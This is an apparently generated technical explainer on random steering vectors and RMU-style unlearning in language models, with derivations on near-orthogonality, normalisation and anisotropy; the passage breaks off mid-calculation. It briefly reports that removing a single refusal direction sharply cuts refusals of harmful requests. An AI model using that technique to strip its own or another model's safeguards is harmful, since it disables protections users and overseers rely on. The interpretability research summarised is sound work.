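# What pushing activations toward random directions does inside language models

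## Random directions, steering and unlearning: the background

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer to predict the next word. Researchers can change these numbers partway through by pushing them in a particular direction. They usually pick a direction associated with some property of text, such as a cheerful tone or a refusal to answer, but sometimes they pick one at random.

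One of the two main uses of random directions is as a control in steering, the practice of adding a vector to a model's internal numbers while it runs, without changing its weights. If adding a vector makes a model explain things by analogy, any other vector of the same length might have done the same. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) describes a test of this on Gemma-2-9B-IT, a chat model from Google. Random vectors of the same length left the model's score at about 3.22, while the analogy vector raised it to 3.94, and the paper concludes that the effect depends on the vector's direction.

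The other use is in machine unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) to remove knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon or mount a cyberattack. RMU trains the model so that its activations on these topics move toward a fixed random vector. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues report in *Beyond forgetting* (2026) that later methods of this family have mostly kept the random target, and they liken its effect to flooding the model with noise.

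Both uses tend to rest on the assumption that a random direction has no meaning for the model, so its effect comes only from the size of the push. If that is wrong, a steering control doesn't cleanly measure the effect of a push of that size, and an unlearning target meant only to erase could also introduce unintended behaviour. Testing the assumption takes care because researchers use both "random" and "neutral" in several ways.

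### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector. The vector then goes through a stack of layers, 12 in GPT-2-small and 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. A token's vector at a given layer is called its activation. It has 768 coordinates in GPT-2-small and 1,600 in the larger GPT-2-XL.

Each layer does two things to an activation x, which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write as

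x̃ = x + Attn(x)

x′ = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

The attention step (Attn) brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP step, a small feed-forward network, works on one token at a time. Each step adds its output to the token's running vector, called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts this vector into probabilities for the next token. Because layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, a vector that a researcher inserts at layer 10 stays there unless a later layer's output cancels it.

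The equations leave out normalisation. Before each attention or MLP step, the model rescales a copy of the running vector to a standard size. GPT-2 does this with LayerNorm, which subtracts the coordinates' mean from each one and then divides by their standard deviation. Llama, Mistral and Qwen models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the coordinates. Both then multiply each coordinate by a learned weight. Because only LayerNorm subtracts the mean, it completely removes a change that raises every coordinate by the same amount, while RMSNorm does not.

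*Characterizing stable regions* (2024) points out that normalisation keeps activations close to the surface of a sphere. Normalisation also makes an activation's length matter much less to the next layer than its direction. The effect of an added vector depends on its length relative to the activation's. If the two are equally long and at right angles, their sum points 45 degrees away from the original activation. A very long vector also weakens the influence of later layers, because their outputs stay the same size while the residual stream they are added to is longer.

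### Concept vectors

Many properties of text seem to correspond to directions in activation space. A vector along such a direction is called a concept vector, and the standard way to find one is difference-in-means. Arditi and colleagues ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations of each set at a given layer and token position, and subtracted one average from the other. The direction of the resulting vector shows how the two sets differ on average, and its length is the distance between their averages. They repeated this at different layers and positions and kept the most effective vector for each model. In 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, adding this vector made the model refuse harmless requests, and removing its direction from the residual stream sharply reduced refusals of harmful ones.

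A simpler method, used by Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, subtracts the activations for one short prompt from those for another, such as "Love" minus "Hate". A more elaborate method trains a probe, a linear classifier that predicts the property from the activation, and uses its weights as the vector.

A model appears to represent far more concepts than its activations have coordinates. The leading explanation is superposition, in which each feature, or elementary concept, has its own direction. These directions overlap slightly, but the overlaps do limited harm because only a few features are active at once. Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, use rough figures of 100 active features out of 20,000. If superposition is right, a random vector should disturb many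 features, but each only slightly. This is probably the best theoretical reason to expect a random vector to be harmless, though Heimersheim and Mendel add that the evidence is messy.

Part of the mess comes from sparse autoencoders, the usual tool for finding features. A sparse autoencoder is a small network with two halves. The encoder converts an activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from that list. In the version that Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, describe,

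z = TopK(Wₑᵀx)

x̂ = W_d z

where TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Ideally each entry of z switches on for one recognisable thing, such as Python code, and the matching column of W_d then serves as a concept vector. When Heimersheim and Mendel fed random directions to a sparse autoencoder, the number of features that switched on ranged from 10 to 20,000, most often around 30. That is fewer than "a little of everything" would suggest, though they doubt that the encoder is the right instrument for this.

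### Adding a vector and replacing an activation

Steering changes an activation x, at a chosen layer, to

x + αv

where v is a vector of length 1 and α sets the size of the push. The formula is the same whether v is a concept vector or a random one, which is what makes the random one a natural control.

Researchers set the size of the push in different ways. Korznikov and colleagues use α = c·μ, where μ is the average length of activations at that layer and c runs from 0.25 to 2. This convention is the easiest to compare across models, because a c of 1 always means a push as long as the average activation. Arditi and colleagues add the difference-in-means vector at its natural length. Turner and colleagues multiply the raw difference between two prompts by a coefficient, so the same coefficient can produce pushes of very different lengths. Their "Anger" minus "Calm" vector worked at a coefficient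 of 10, which made it nearly ten times as long as the activations it was added to. They roughly estimated that about 90% of the residual stream after normalisation then came from the vector and the rest from the prompt. Researchers also steer at different positions. Some push every token, while others push only the first few or only the newly generated ones.

Addition leaves x in place. Whatever the earlier layers had worked out about the token is still in the sum, even if the push makes it harder to use. RMU aims at something more drastic. Its target for an activation on an unwanted topic is c·u, where u is the fixed random vector and c sets the length, and x does not appear in the target at all. The change is also permanent, since RMU trains the weights, with a second term in the loss to hold activations on other topics where they were. (The texts on unwanted topics form the forget set,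 the others the retain set.)

*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes both kinds of target. In Adaptive RMU, the target's length scales with that of the original activation, but its direction is still that of u. In the Random Steering Vector variant, the target is z + cε, where z is the activation in the original model and ε is a random unit vector. This target is a steered activation, and training changes the weights so that the model produces it without a vector being added at inference.

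If RMU training fully succeeded, every token in the forget set would have the same activation at the chosen layer, and later layers could no longer use that activation to distinguish the tokens. A constant vector in any direction would have this effect, so a model's failure on the forget set is weak evidence about u in particular. If adding a random vector to the activation changes the model's behaviour, that result is more informative, because the original activation is still present.

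### How researchers draw a random vector

The random vector used in steering is usually isotropic, meaning that every direction is equally likely. Researchers draw each coordinate from a normal distribution with mean zero and rescale the result to the length they want, which amounts to picking a point uniformly on a sphere. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) also tries vectors whose entries are randomly +1 or −1, which favour no direction on average either.

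RMU draws each entry of u uniformly from between 0 and 1, then rescales the vector. Because no entry is negative, all these vectors point partly in the direction where all coordinates are equal. LayerNorm removes that direction, but RMSNorm keeps it. *The WMDP Benchmark* tested RMU on Zephyr-7B, Yi-34B and Mixtral, which all use RMSNorm. Dang and colleagues prove that a random target will almost certainly have very little overlap with any given concept vector, but their proof assumes the target is drawn uniformly from the sphere, so it does not cover vectors drawn by RMU's original method.

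Real activations are concentrated in a few directions (anisotropy), but isotropic random vectors are not. A covariance-matched random vector is instead drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and the same spread in each direction as real activations. Heimersheim and Mendel adopted this method for GPT-2-small because isotropic directions behaved so differently that they made a poor baseline. Their first version pushed from the current activation x toward a random target, so the direction contained −x, and part of the measured effect came from subtracting the original activation. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) corrected this by using the difference between two random draws, neither of which involves x.

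Instead of sampling from a normal distribution, a researcher can subtract one real activation from another, taken from an unrelated text. If activations are sums of features, this difference is a combination of real features, some with a negative sign. Lee and Heimersheim use single pairs. Averaging the differences over many unrelated pairs imitates difference-in-means with meaningless labels, which makes the average an attractive control for a concept vector found by difference-in-means. The average shrinks as the number of pairs grows, so it needs rescaling. By the central limit theorem, it also loses the distinctive structure of a single difference and comes to resemble a covariance-matched random vector.

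However a random vector is made, it also has to match the length of the vector it is compared with. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) reports one comparison without matched lengths and one with them. In the first, every random vector has length 1, whatever the length of the language vectors, so a difference in results could come from size or direction. The second, on school maths problems, matches the lengths and so isolates the effect of direction. The language vectors scored 65.87 there, against 62.43 for the random ones, and did better in 10 of 12 languages.

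### Four senses of "neutral"

A researcher who calls a random vector neutral may mean any of four things:

- It has no overlap with a given concept. The test is the cosine similarity between the random vector and a concept vector, which should be close to zero. The result holds only for the concept in question. If a model's features together span the whole activation space, no vector can be at right angles to all of them.
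- It causes no unusual response in later layers. Here researchers compare late activations or next-token probabilities with and without the push. "Unusual" requires a yardstick, normally other vectors of the same length.
- It causes no change in a measured behaviour, such as how often the model refuses or how positive its text is. An average over many random vectors can hide individual vectors with strong effects.
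- It does no damage to general ability, as measured by exams such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test in many subjects, or by the fluency of the text.

The last of these can fail even when the steering direction represents no concept. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* describes a method that fits steering strength to a target task. When the method used random directions instead of meaningful ones and the target was school maths, average accuracy over 11 tasks fell by about 9 to 13 points in four models.

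A random vector can also have no overlap with a concept's direction and still change how often the concept appears in a model's output. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, an open chat model, to predict whether the next event in a story would change the relations between characters. They then steered the model along the probe's direction while it wrote, with 100 stories per condition. Steering at a strength of 16 standard deviations of the activations along that direction raised the share of these social events by 17 percentage points, and steering the opposite way lowered it by 24. Their control, a random vector of the same length at an exact right angle to the probe's direction, also lowered the share, both at this strength and at twice this strength.

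Jung and colleagues used a single random vector, so the drop may be specific to that vector. Their score also counts a story with no events as having no social events, and it includes stories that broke down into repetition. Some of the drop could therefore come from general damage to the writing rather than a specific effect on social events.

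## What high-dimensional geometry does and does not guarantee

Jung and colleagues made their random vector exactly orthogonal (at a right angle) to the probe's direction. An ordinary random draw would have come close anyway, because in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost always nearly orthogonal to any direction fixed beforehand. This is the main mathematical reason for treating random vectors as neutral, but it covers only the first of the four senses of "neutral", and only for one concept at a time.

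### One random vector and one fixed direction

Let w be a fixed vector of length 1, such as a rescaled concept vector. Let u be a random vector of length 1, with every direction equally likely. Their cosine similarity is the dot product u·w. Rotating the coordinate axes does not change the distribution of u, so we can rotate them until w points along the first axis. The cosine similarity is then u₁, the first coordinate of u.

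Since u and −u are equally likely, u₁ has mean 0. Since u has length 1, its d squared coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry they all have the same expected value. Hence

E[u₁²] = 1/d

and the standard deviation of the cosine is 1/√d. At d = 4,096, the width of LLaMA-2-7B, this is 1/64, or about 0.016. Roughly two draws in three then fall within 0.9 degrees of a right angle.

Only u has to be random. The other vector can point in any direction, as long as nobody chose it after looking at u. *Phase Transition in Limiting Distributions of Coherence of High-Dimensional Random Matrices* (2011) also uses the cosine between a fixed vector and a uniformly random one. If a researcher tries many random vectors and keeps the one that most reduces refusals, that vector is no longer a random draw with respect to refusal.

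*Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) gives the whole distribution of the angle θ. Its density is proportional to (sin θ)^(d−2), because the unit vectors at angle θ from w form a sphere of radius sin θ, whose surface area shrinks very fast as θ moves away from 90 degrees. At d = 4,096, the density at 80 degrees is about 6 × 10⁻²⁸ times the density at 90 degrees (own calculation). The paper also proves that the deviation from a right angle, multiplied by √(d − 2), approaches a standard normal distribution as d grows. The fit is already close at d = 5, so for language models it is safe to treat the cosine as normal with standard deviation 1/√d.

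### Proposition 1 and its proof

In their 2026 paper on unlearning, Dang and colleagues turn near-orthogonality into a guarantee about concept vectors. Their Proposition 1 assumes that λ is a concept vector of length 1 and that u comes uniformly from the unit sphere in d dimensions. Then, for any ε > √(2 ln 2/(d − 1)),

|u·λ| ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − 2 exp(−(d − 1)ε²/2).

The condition on ε only excludes values so small that the bound would be zero or negative. At d = 4,096, those are values below about 0.018.

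The proof rests on Lévy's lemma, a standard result about functions on high-dimensional spheres. Suppose that the values of a function f at two points never differ by more than L times the distance between the points. Then the probability that f(u) differs from its mean by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−(d − 1)ε²/(2L²)). Here f(u) = u·λ, which has mean 0. For two points u and v on the sphere, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

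|f(u) − f(v)| = |(u − v)·λ| ≤ ‖u − v‖

because λ has length 1. So L = 1, and the proposition follows.

The guarantee depends heavily on the width of the model. The table gives own calculations for ε = 0.05.

| Width d | Standard deviation of the cosine | Draws with a cosine beyond ±0.05 (normal approximation) | Upper limit from Proposition 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 (GPT-2-small) | 0.036 | 17% | 77% |
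| 1,600 (GPT-2-XL) | 0.025 | 4.6% | 27% |
| 4,096 (LLaMA-2-7B) | 0.016 | 0.14% | 1.2% |
| 8,192 | 0.011 | 0.0006% | 0.007% |

The proposition overstates the risk about ninefold at 4,096 dimensions, which doesn't matter if the aim is only to show that the risk is small. But in GPT-2-small, about one random vector in six has a cosine beyond 0.05 with any given concept.

Dang and colleagues draw three conclusions. First, a random target is unlikely to line up with concept vectors. Second, training should use one fixed random target, because targets redrawn at every step would be nearly orthogonal and pull the activations in conflicting directions. Third, removing a random direction from activations, instead of adding one, should do little, since it deletes components unrelated to any concept. They also measured the cosines between random vectors and their own directions for truthfulness, sentiment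 and refusal, and found them concentrated around zero.

Their first conclusion is about several concept vectors, but the proposition is about only one. Considering three concepts instead of one makes little difference to the odds, but a model may have a million, which could make a much larger difference.

### A million features

Suppose a model with 4,096 dimensions has a million features whose directions are independent and evenly spread. I calculate from the normal approximation that a random vector would have a cosine beyond ±0.05 with about 1,400 of them, half positive and half negative. The largest cosine would be near 0.08.

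The expected count is a million times 0.14%, or 1,400, whether or not the features are independent. Their arrangement does affect how much the count varies between draws. If the features are independent, the standard deviation is only about 37. If they form tight clusters, most random vectors miss nearly all the clusters and a few overlap with a whole cluster at once. Two random vectors could then have quite different effects, which is a reason to use many random vectors as controls and to look at them individually.

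Adding up the features' separate probabilities of failure extends Proposition 1 to all of them. For ε = 0.1, the bound for one feature is about 2.6 in a billion, so the chance that any of a million features has a cosine beyond 0.1 is at most 0.26%, whatever their arrangement. For ε = 0.05, the sum is far above 1, so it provides no guarantee (own calculations).

By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared cosines between u and any 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions add up to 1, so they cannot all be smaller than 1/4,096. If u overlaps less with some of these directions, it must overlap more with others. A random vector still overlaps with the features, but only slightly with each one.

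Features also overlap with each other. Cai and colleagues derive how close the closest pair among n random vectors will be. For a million vectors in 4,096 dimensions, their formula puts the largest cosine near 0.11 (own calculation). If features are spread roughly like random directions, a random vector is about as orthogonal to the features as they are to one another. The refusal vector would also be nearly orthogonal to almost every other feature, yet adding it makes chat models refuse harmless requests, so near-orthogonality to most features cannot by itself make a vector harmless. A concept vector differs from a random vector because it has a cosine close to 1 with one particular feature, which a random vector almost certainly does not have.

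### Small cosines and large pushes

A push whose cosine with a given direction is only 0.016 may still matter along that direction, because its effect also depends on the push's length and on how much activations normally vary in that direction.

Suppose, for simplicity, that activations have length R and are isotropic, so that they vary equally in all directions. Then the component of an activation along any direction w has a standard deviation of R/√d, for the same reason that the cosine has a standard deviation of 1/√d. Now add a random vector of length R, which corresponds to a steering coefficient of 1. It shifts the activation along w by R(u·w), and this shift also has a standard deviation of R/√d. The ratio is

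typical shift ÷ natural standard deviation = (R/√d) ÷ (R/√d) = 1.

A random vector as long as the activation (a coefficient of 1) shifts the activation along a typical direction by about one natural standard deviation, regardless of the model's width. The typical shift is two standard deviations at a coefficient of 2 and a quarter of one at 0.25. At a coefficient of 1, the 1,400 features with cosines beyond 0.05 shift by more than 3.2 standard deviations, and the most affected feature shifts by about five (own calculations).

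Under isotropy, the activation of a token from unrelated text is itself a random vector of length R. Steering with a random vector at a coefficient of 1 is then much like adding a second, unrelated activation to the current one. Whether the model still works normally depends on its later layers, and the cosine gives no information about them.

A concept vector of the same length shifts activations along its own direction by √d standard deviations, or 64 in a 4,096-dimensional model. A random vector of that length has far less effect on the concept under study, because it spreads the same total displacement over all the other directions. This is the best geometric argument for random controls. The comparison also helps to convert between standard deviations and steering coefficients. Jung and colleagues steered at 16 standard deviations along their probe's direction, which under isotropy and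 at a width of 4,096 would be a coefficient of only 0.25.

All of this assumes that activations vary equally in every direction. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so a shift of the same size can be tiny relative to the normal variation in one direction and extreme in another.

Removing a random direction is a different matter. Removing u from an activation x deletes the component (x·u)u, whose length is typically 1/√d of the activation's, or about 1.6% at d = 4,096. This holds for any x, isotropic or not, because u is random. It bears out the third conclusion of Dang and colleagues, but only for removal in the strict sense. Their training target is

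x − c(x·u)u

which removes the direction exactly when c = 1. On MUSE, a benchmark for unlearning books and news articles, they used c = 400 for news and c = 450 for books. In a 4,096-dimensional model, those values move the target away from x by typically six or seven times the length of x (own calculation). The cosine is as small as before, but multiplying it by 450 makes it a very large push, and on the books the random version also destroyed nearly all the knowledge that the model was supposed to keep.

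### What normalisation does to everything else

A long vector also affects directions with which it has no overlap at all, because the model normalises the residual stream before each attention or MLP step. Take an activation x and add an orthogonal vector r times as long. By Pythagoras, the length grows by a factor of √(1 + r²). Normalisation brings it back to the standard size, and in doing so multiplies everything that was in x by

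1/√(1 + r²).

This is 0.97 at r = 0.25, 0.89 at r = 0.5, 0.71 at r = 1 and 0.45 at r = 2 (own calculations). At r = 10 it is about 0.10, which agrees with Turner and colleagues' rough estimate that their "Anger" minus "Calm" vector left the prompt with about a tenth of the normalised residual stream.

Suppose a researcher adds the vector immediately before the last normalisation, at r = 1. The original content's contribution to the score of each possible next word falls to 0.71 of its former size, which flattens the probabilities just as raising the sampling temperature from 1 to 1.41 would. The random vector also adds a fixed bias for some words and against others. If the researcher adds the vector at an earlier layer, later layers add their own outputs and may partly restore the original content's share.

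The shrinkage is a pure effect of size, since any orthogonal vector of the same length causes the same amount. This is why a random control has to match the length of the concept vector. But matching the length may not be enough, because a concept vector need not be orthogonal to the activation. If the cosine between them is k, the factor for content orthogonal to the added vector becomes

1/√(1 + r² + 2rk).

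With r = 1, the shrinkage factor is 0.62 for k = 0.3, 0.85 for k = −0.3, and 0.71 for a random vector (own calculations). So pushing with a concept vector and pushing against it can shrink the rest of the activation by different amounts, and the random control matches neither. A researcher could correct for this by measuring the length of the sum and adjusting the random vector until it causes the same shrinkage.

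More generally, when vectors are spread uniformly over a sphere, their components along two orthogonal directions are uncorrelated but not independent. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024), which concerns statistical tests of whether a concept matters to a prediction, includes a proof. If a vector of length 1 has a component of 0.9 in one direction, its component in an orthogonal direction cannot exceed 0.44, because the squares of the two can add up to at most 1. Normalisation puts the same kind of limit on activations.

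### Random vectors that share a direction

Proposition 1 does not cover RMU's random target, because the target's entries are uniform between 0 and 1, as Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) also note in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*. Such targets are not spread evenly across all directions.

Let a and b be two such draws before rescaling, and let **1** be the vector whose entries are all 1. Each entry of a has mean 1/2, and its square has mean 1/3. Because a and b are independent, the product of two matching entries has mean 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. In a high-dimensional space the sums over all d coordinates stay close to their expected values, so

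cos(a, b) ≈ (d/4) ÷ (d/3) = 3/4

cos(a, **1**) ≈ (d/2) ÷ (√d × √(d/3)) = √3/2 ≈ 0.87.

Rescaling vectors does not change the cosine between them, so the results also hold for unit vectors. Any two RMU targets are about 41 degrees apart, and each lies about 30 degrees from the all-ones direction (a cosine of about 0.87). These angles hardly vary, with standard deviations of about 0.005 and 0.0025 for the two cosines at d = 4,096 (own calculations). By Proposition 1, a vector drawn uniformly from the sphere has a probability below 10⁻⁶⁰⁰ of having a cosine of at least 0.87 with a fixed direction.

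Three quarters of an RMU target's squared length therefore comes from a component along **1** that is the same for every random seed. The remaining quarter comes from a component that differs between seeds.

LayerNorm removes the part that targets from different seeds share. As *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) shows, LayerNorm then rescales the rest to length √d, which enlarges the part that differs between seeds. Two targets are then nearly orthogonal, much as if drawn from the whole sphere. The RMSNorm models in the original RMU experiments keep the shared part, so repeating such an experiment with five seeds tests five variations on one direction rather than five unrelated directions.

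The shared part also largely determines how much a target overlaps with a concept. If a concept vector has a cosine of 0.1 with **1**, every RMU target has a cosine of about 0.087 with that concept vector, give or take 0.008 (own calculation at d = 4,096). If the concept vector is orthogonal to **1**, only the random part can overlap with it, and the typical cosine is 0.008, half that of an ordinary random vector.

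Some evidence supports the second case. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization* compared models that use LayerNorm with models that use RMSNorm, and found that in both kinds the activations have, on average, no component along **1**. Concept vectors computed from differences between activations may then also have little component along **1**, and RMU targets could be nearly orthogonal to them. But Proposition 1 does not establish this, so it would need to be checked in trained models for each concept. The same finding suggests that RMU sends activations toward a direction that the model ordinarily hardly uses, whether or not that direction overlaps with named concepts.

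The problem is easy to avoid. The Random Steering Vector variant in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* draws its direction from a normal distribution centred on zero, so Proposition 1 applies to it. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) instead draws each entry independently as +1 or −1. These vectors lie only at the corners of a cube, so Proposition 1 does not strictly cover them. However, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for sums of independent terms, gives nearly the same limit of 2 exp(−dε²/2). The paper credits this choice with "stable and interpretable directional control". Random signs are no more likely to line up with a concept than normally distributed entries are, so the geometry gives no reason to expect such control from the signs themselves. The control more plausibly comes from another part of the method,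 which weights coordinates by their importance to the text in question.

### Orthogonal by which measure?

All the cosines so far use the ordinary, or Euclidean, dot product. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, argue that training gives no reason to prefer it. Their argument concerns the last step of a language model, which represents the context x by a vector λ(x) and each possible next word y by an output vector γ(y). The probability of each word is

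P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)·γ(y)).

For any invertible matrix A, replacing every γ(y) with Aγ(y) and every λ(x) with (A⁻¹)ᵀλ(x) leaves their dot products unchanged, so every probability stays the same. Training depends on these vectors only through the probabilities, so it cannot favour one version over the other. But the angles between concept vectors generally differ, so two concepts can be orthogonal in one version and far from orthogonal in the other.

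Park and colleagues therefore choose an inner product (a rule for computing lengths and angles) on the basis of meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without the other. Language and gender are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. A change from English to French and a change from English to Russian are not. A causal inner product is one that makes every pair of causally separable concepts orthogonal. To find one, they assume that the value of one concept in a word picked at random from the vocabulary carries no information about the value of a separable concept. This leads to a family of solutions with d free parameters. They have no principle for choosing among them and use the simplest,

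⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the output vectors across the vocabulary. This is equivalent to whitening, which means stretching and squeezing the space until the output vectors have the same spread in every direction, and then measuring angles as usual.

For example, suppose that two-dimensional output vectors have variance 1 along both axes and a correlation of 0.6 between them. The axes are at right angles under the Euclidean inner product, but under the causal inner product their cosine is −0.6, an angle of about 127 degrees (own calculation).

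Park and colleagues compared the Euclidean and causal inner products on 27 concepts, most of them grammatical, such as verb forms and plurals. In LLaMA-2-7B, most separable concepts were nearly orthogonal by either measure, which surprised the researchers. But the English-to-French direction had little Euclidean overlap with the French-to-German and French-to-Spanish directions, although all three involve French, while the causal inner product showed a clear overlap. In Gemma-2B, the Euclidean inner product did not reflect meaning at all, while the causal one still did. Two concepts can therefore be related even when their vectors are orthogonal in the Euclidean sense, and how often this happens varies between models.

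*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* disputes the evidence for the causal inner product, arguing that whitening makes almost everything look orthogonal. After whitening, words for joy are spread around zero on the sadness axis, although one would expect opposites to have negative values there. The same pattern appears for categories of random objects, such as one containing "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine", and for random output vectors from an untrained model. If a model had at least as many dimensions as words in its vocabulary, whitening could make all the word vectors exactly orthogonal, and the pattern would hold for any categories, however arbitrary. Real vocabularies exceed the number of dimensions, but in thousands of dimensions vectors are still nearly orthogonal by default.

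The objection weakens the case for this particular inner product, but it doesn't restore the case for the Euclidean one, because the argument about the matrix A still holds. It also applies to random steering vectors. If nonsense categories and opposites come out nearly orthogonal, then near-orthogonality is poor evidence that two vectors are unrelated. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) use the dispute as an example in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, where they argue that a claim about orthogonality is incomplete unless it specifies the inner product.

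Changing the inner product also weakens the guarantee for random vectors. Suppose a concept lies along a principal axis of the new inner product, and this axis has m times the average weight. If m is small compared with d, a vector drawn uniformly in the Euclidean sense has a typical cosine of √(m/d) with the concept. At d = 4,096 and m = 100, this is 0.16 instead of the Euclidean 0.016 (own calculation). The causal inner product gives large weights to the axes along which the output vectors vary least.

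Even "every direction equally likely" presupposes an inner product, because a change of coordinates can turn a sphere into an ellipsoid, and a distribution that was uniform over the sphere is then no longer uniform. A covariance-matched random vector avoids this problem because, if a matrix A is applied to all the activations, their covariance and the random vector's distribution change accordingly. Only matching the random vector's length to the concept vector's still relies on Euclidean length.

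How much of this carries over to steering is uncertain. Park and colleagues do not address intermediate layers, where researchers usually steer and where RMU sets its target. RMSNorm also gives a reason to keep the Euclidean measure in the residual stream, because it divides each activation by a multiple of its Euclidean length, which makes that length part of the model's computation. Yao and colleagues show that whether Euclidean angles are meaningful depends on where in the model they are measured. Each attention head compares a "query" vector with a "key" vector through a dot product, and the two can be transformed in opposite ways without changing anything the model does. Angles among keys or among queries are therefore not properties of the function the model computes. The same transformation does not change the residual stream, so it gives no reason to distrust angles there.

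### Measuring a concept and changing it

Asking how much a push changes a concept, rather than what angle it makes with the concept's steering vector, removes part of the difficulty. Park and colleagues distinguish between a direction that measures a concept and one that changes it. For the last step of the model, the measuring direction for gender is the difference between the output vectors for a pair of words such as "queen" and "king". Adding a vector v to λ(x) changes the log-odds between the two words by the dot product of v with that difference. This dot product is the same for every choice of A, because the changes to v and to the output vectors cancel.

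For v to change only one concept, it must be orthogonal to the measuring directions of all separable concepts. Park and colleagues compute such a vector by multiplying the measuring direction by Cov(γ)⁻¹. When they added the resulting gender vector in LLaMA-2-7B, "queen" became more likely relative to "king", but "King" did not become more likely relative to "king".

The meaning of a cosine between a random vector and a "concept vector" depends on whether the concept vector is a measuring direction or a displacement. The weights of a probe form a measuring direction, so their dot product with a random push gives the change in the probe's output. A difference-in-means vector is a displacement, so its cosine with a random push only compares two displacements. Yao and colleagues point out that researchers often confuse the two kinds because both are lists of d numbers. Dang and colleagues (2026)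 use probe weights, so for their concepts Proposition 1 limits how far a random push of a given length moves the probe's output at that layer.

Orthogonality between two directions at one layer does not limit how they affect each other at later layers. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this with two orthogonal refusal directions, one found by difference-in-means and one by optimisation. Removing either one from the activations changed how strongly the other appeared at later layers. The paper therefore proposes a stricter criterion, representational independence, which two directions meet if removing one leaves the activations' cosine with the other unchanged at every layer examined. A similar test for steering would add a random vector at one layer and track the concept through all later layers.

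For small pushes, a linear approximation shows what such a test would measure. Let J be the matrix of derivatives that describes how a later activation responds to small changes at the steering layer, and let w be a measuring direction at the later layer. Adding αu changes the later readout by approximately

wᵀJ(αu) = α u·(Jᵀw).

For a given prompt, Jᵀw is a fixed vector, so a random u is nearly orthogonal to it as well, and the typical change is α‖Jᵀw‖/√d (own derivation). The factor 1/√d comes from geometry, but the length of Jᵀw, which measures how strongly the layers in between amplify or dampen a change, depends on the trained weights and the prompt. At a steering coefficient of 1, the push is no longer small, so even this approximation may fail.

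## How real activation spaces depart from the even spread the theory assumes

In most language models that researchers have measured, activations lack the even spread the calculations above assume. Unrelated tokens have similar activations, and a few coordinates often account for most of an activation's length.

### Measuring anisotropy

The usual measure of anisotropy is the average cosine similarity between the activations of unrelated tokens. If f(x) is the activation of token x at a given layer, then

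A = E[cos(f(x), f(y))]

where x and y are random tokens from different texts. If activations pointed in all directions equally often, A would be 0. A value near 1 means that they all lie in a narrow cone.

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, made the first such measurements on contextual models, which give a word a different vector in each sentence. The paper covered BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, an older recurrent network. In GPT-2, A was roughly 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose steeply until any two words pointed in almost the same direction in the last layer. The only layer without anisotropy was ELMo's input layer, which does not use context.

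These numbers make raw cosines hard to interpret. If a word's activations in two sentences have a cosine of 0.95, but two random words have an average cosine of 0.99, then the two uses of the word are less alike than random words are on average, even though 0.95 looks nearly identical. Ethayarajh therefore subtracts A from every similarity score.

### Rogue dimensions

A high A could come from the whole space or from a few coordinates. To find out, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split the cosine into one term per coordinate:

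cos(u, v) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖‖v‖)

Averaging each term over many pairs of tokens gives that coordinate's contribution to A. The researchers measured this contribution in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, each with 12 layers and 768 dimensions, using 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. If all 768 coordinates contributed equally, each would account for 0.13% of the total.

| Model and layer | A | Share of A from the largest coordinate | Share from the largest three |
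|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 6 | 0.49 | 35% | 74% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 97% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 89% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 95% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

Timkey and van Schijndel call these coordinates rogue dimensions. Most have averages far from zero. In XLNet's last layer, one coordinate averages 180, while the others average about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. Without the five coordinates that contributed most to A, A was at most 0.25 in every layer of every model. In Word2Vec and GloVe, older models that give each word a single fixed vector, A was only about 0.1 and no coordinate contributed more than 11% of it.

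A toy case shows how little it takes. Suppose that one of 768 coordinates is always 50 and that the others vary independently around zero with variance 1. For two unrelated tokens, the dot product is about 50² = 2,500, because the other products cancel on average. The squared length of each activation is about 2,500 + 767 = 3,267. The cosine is therefore

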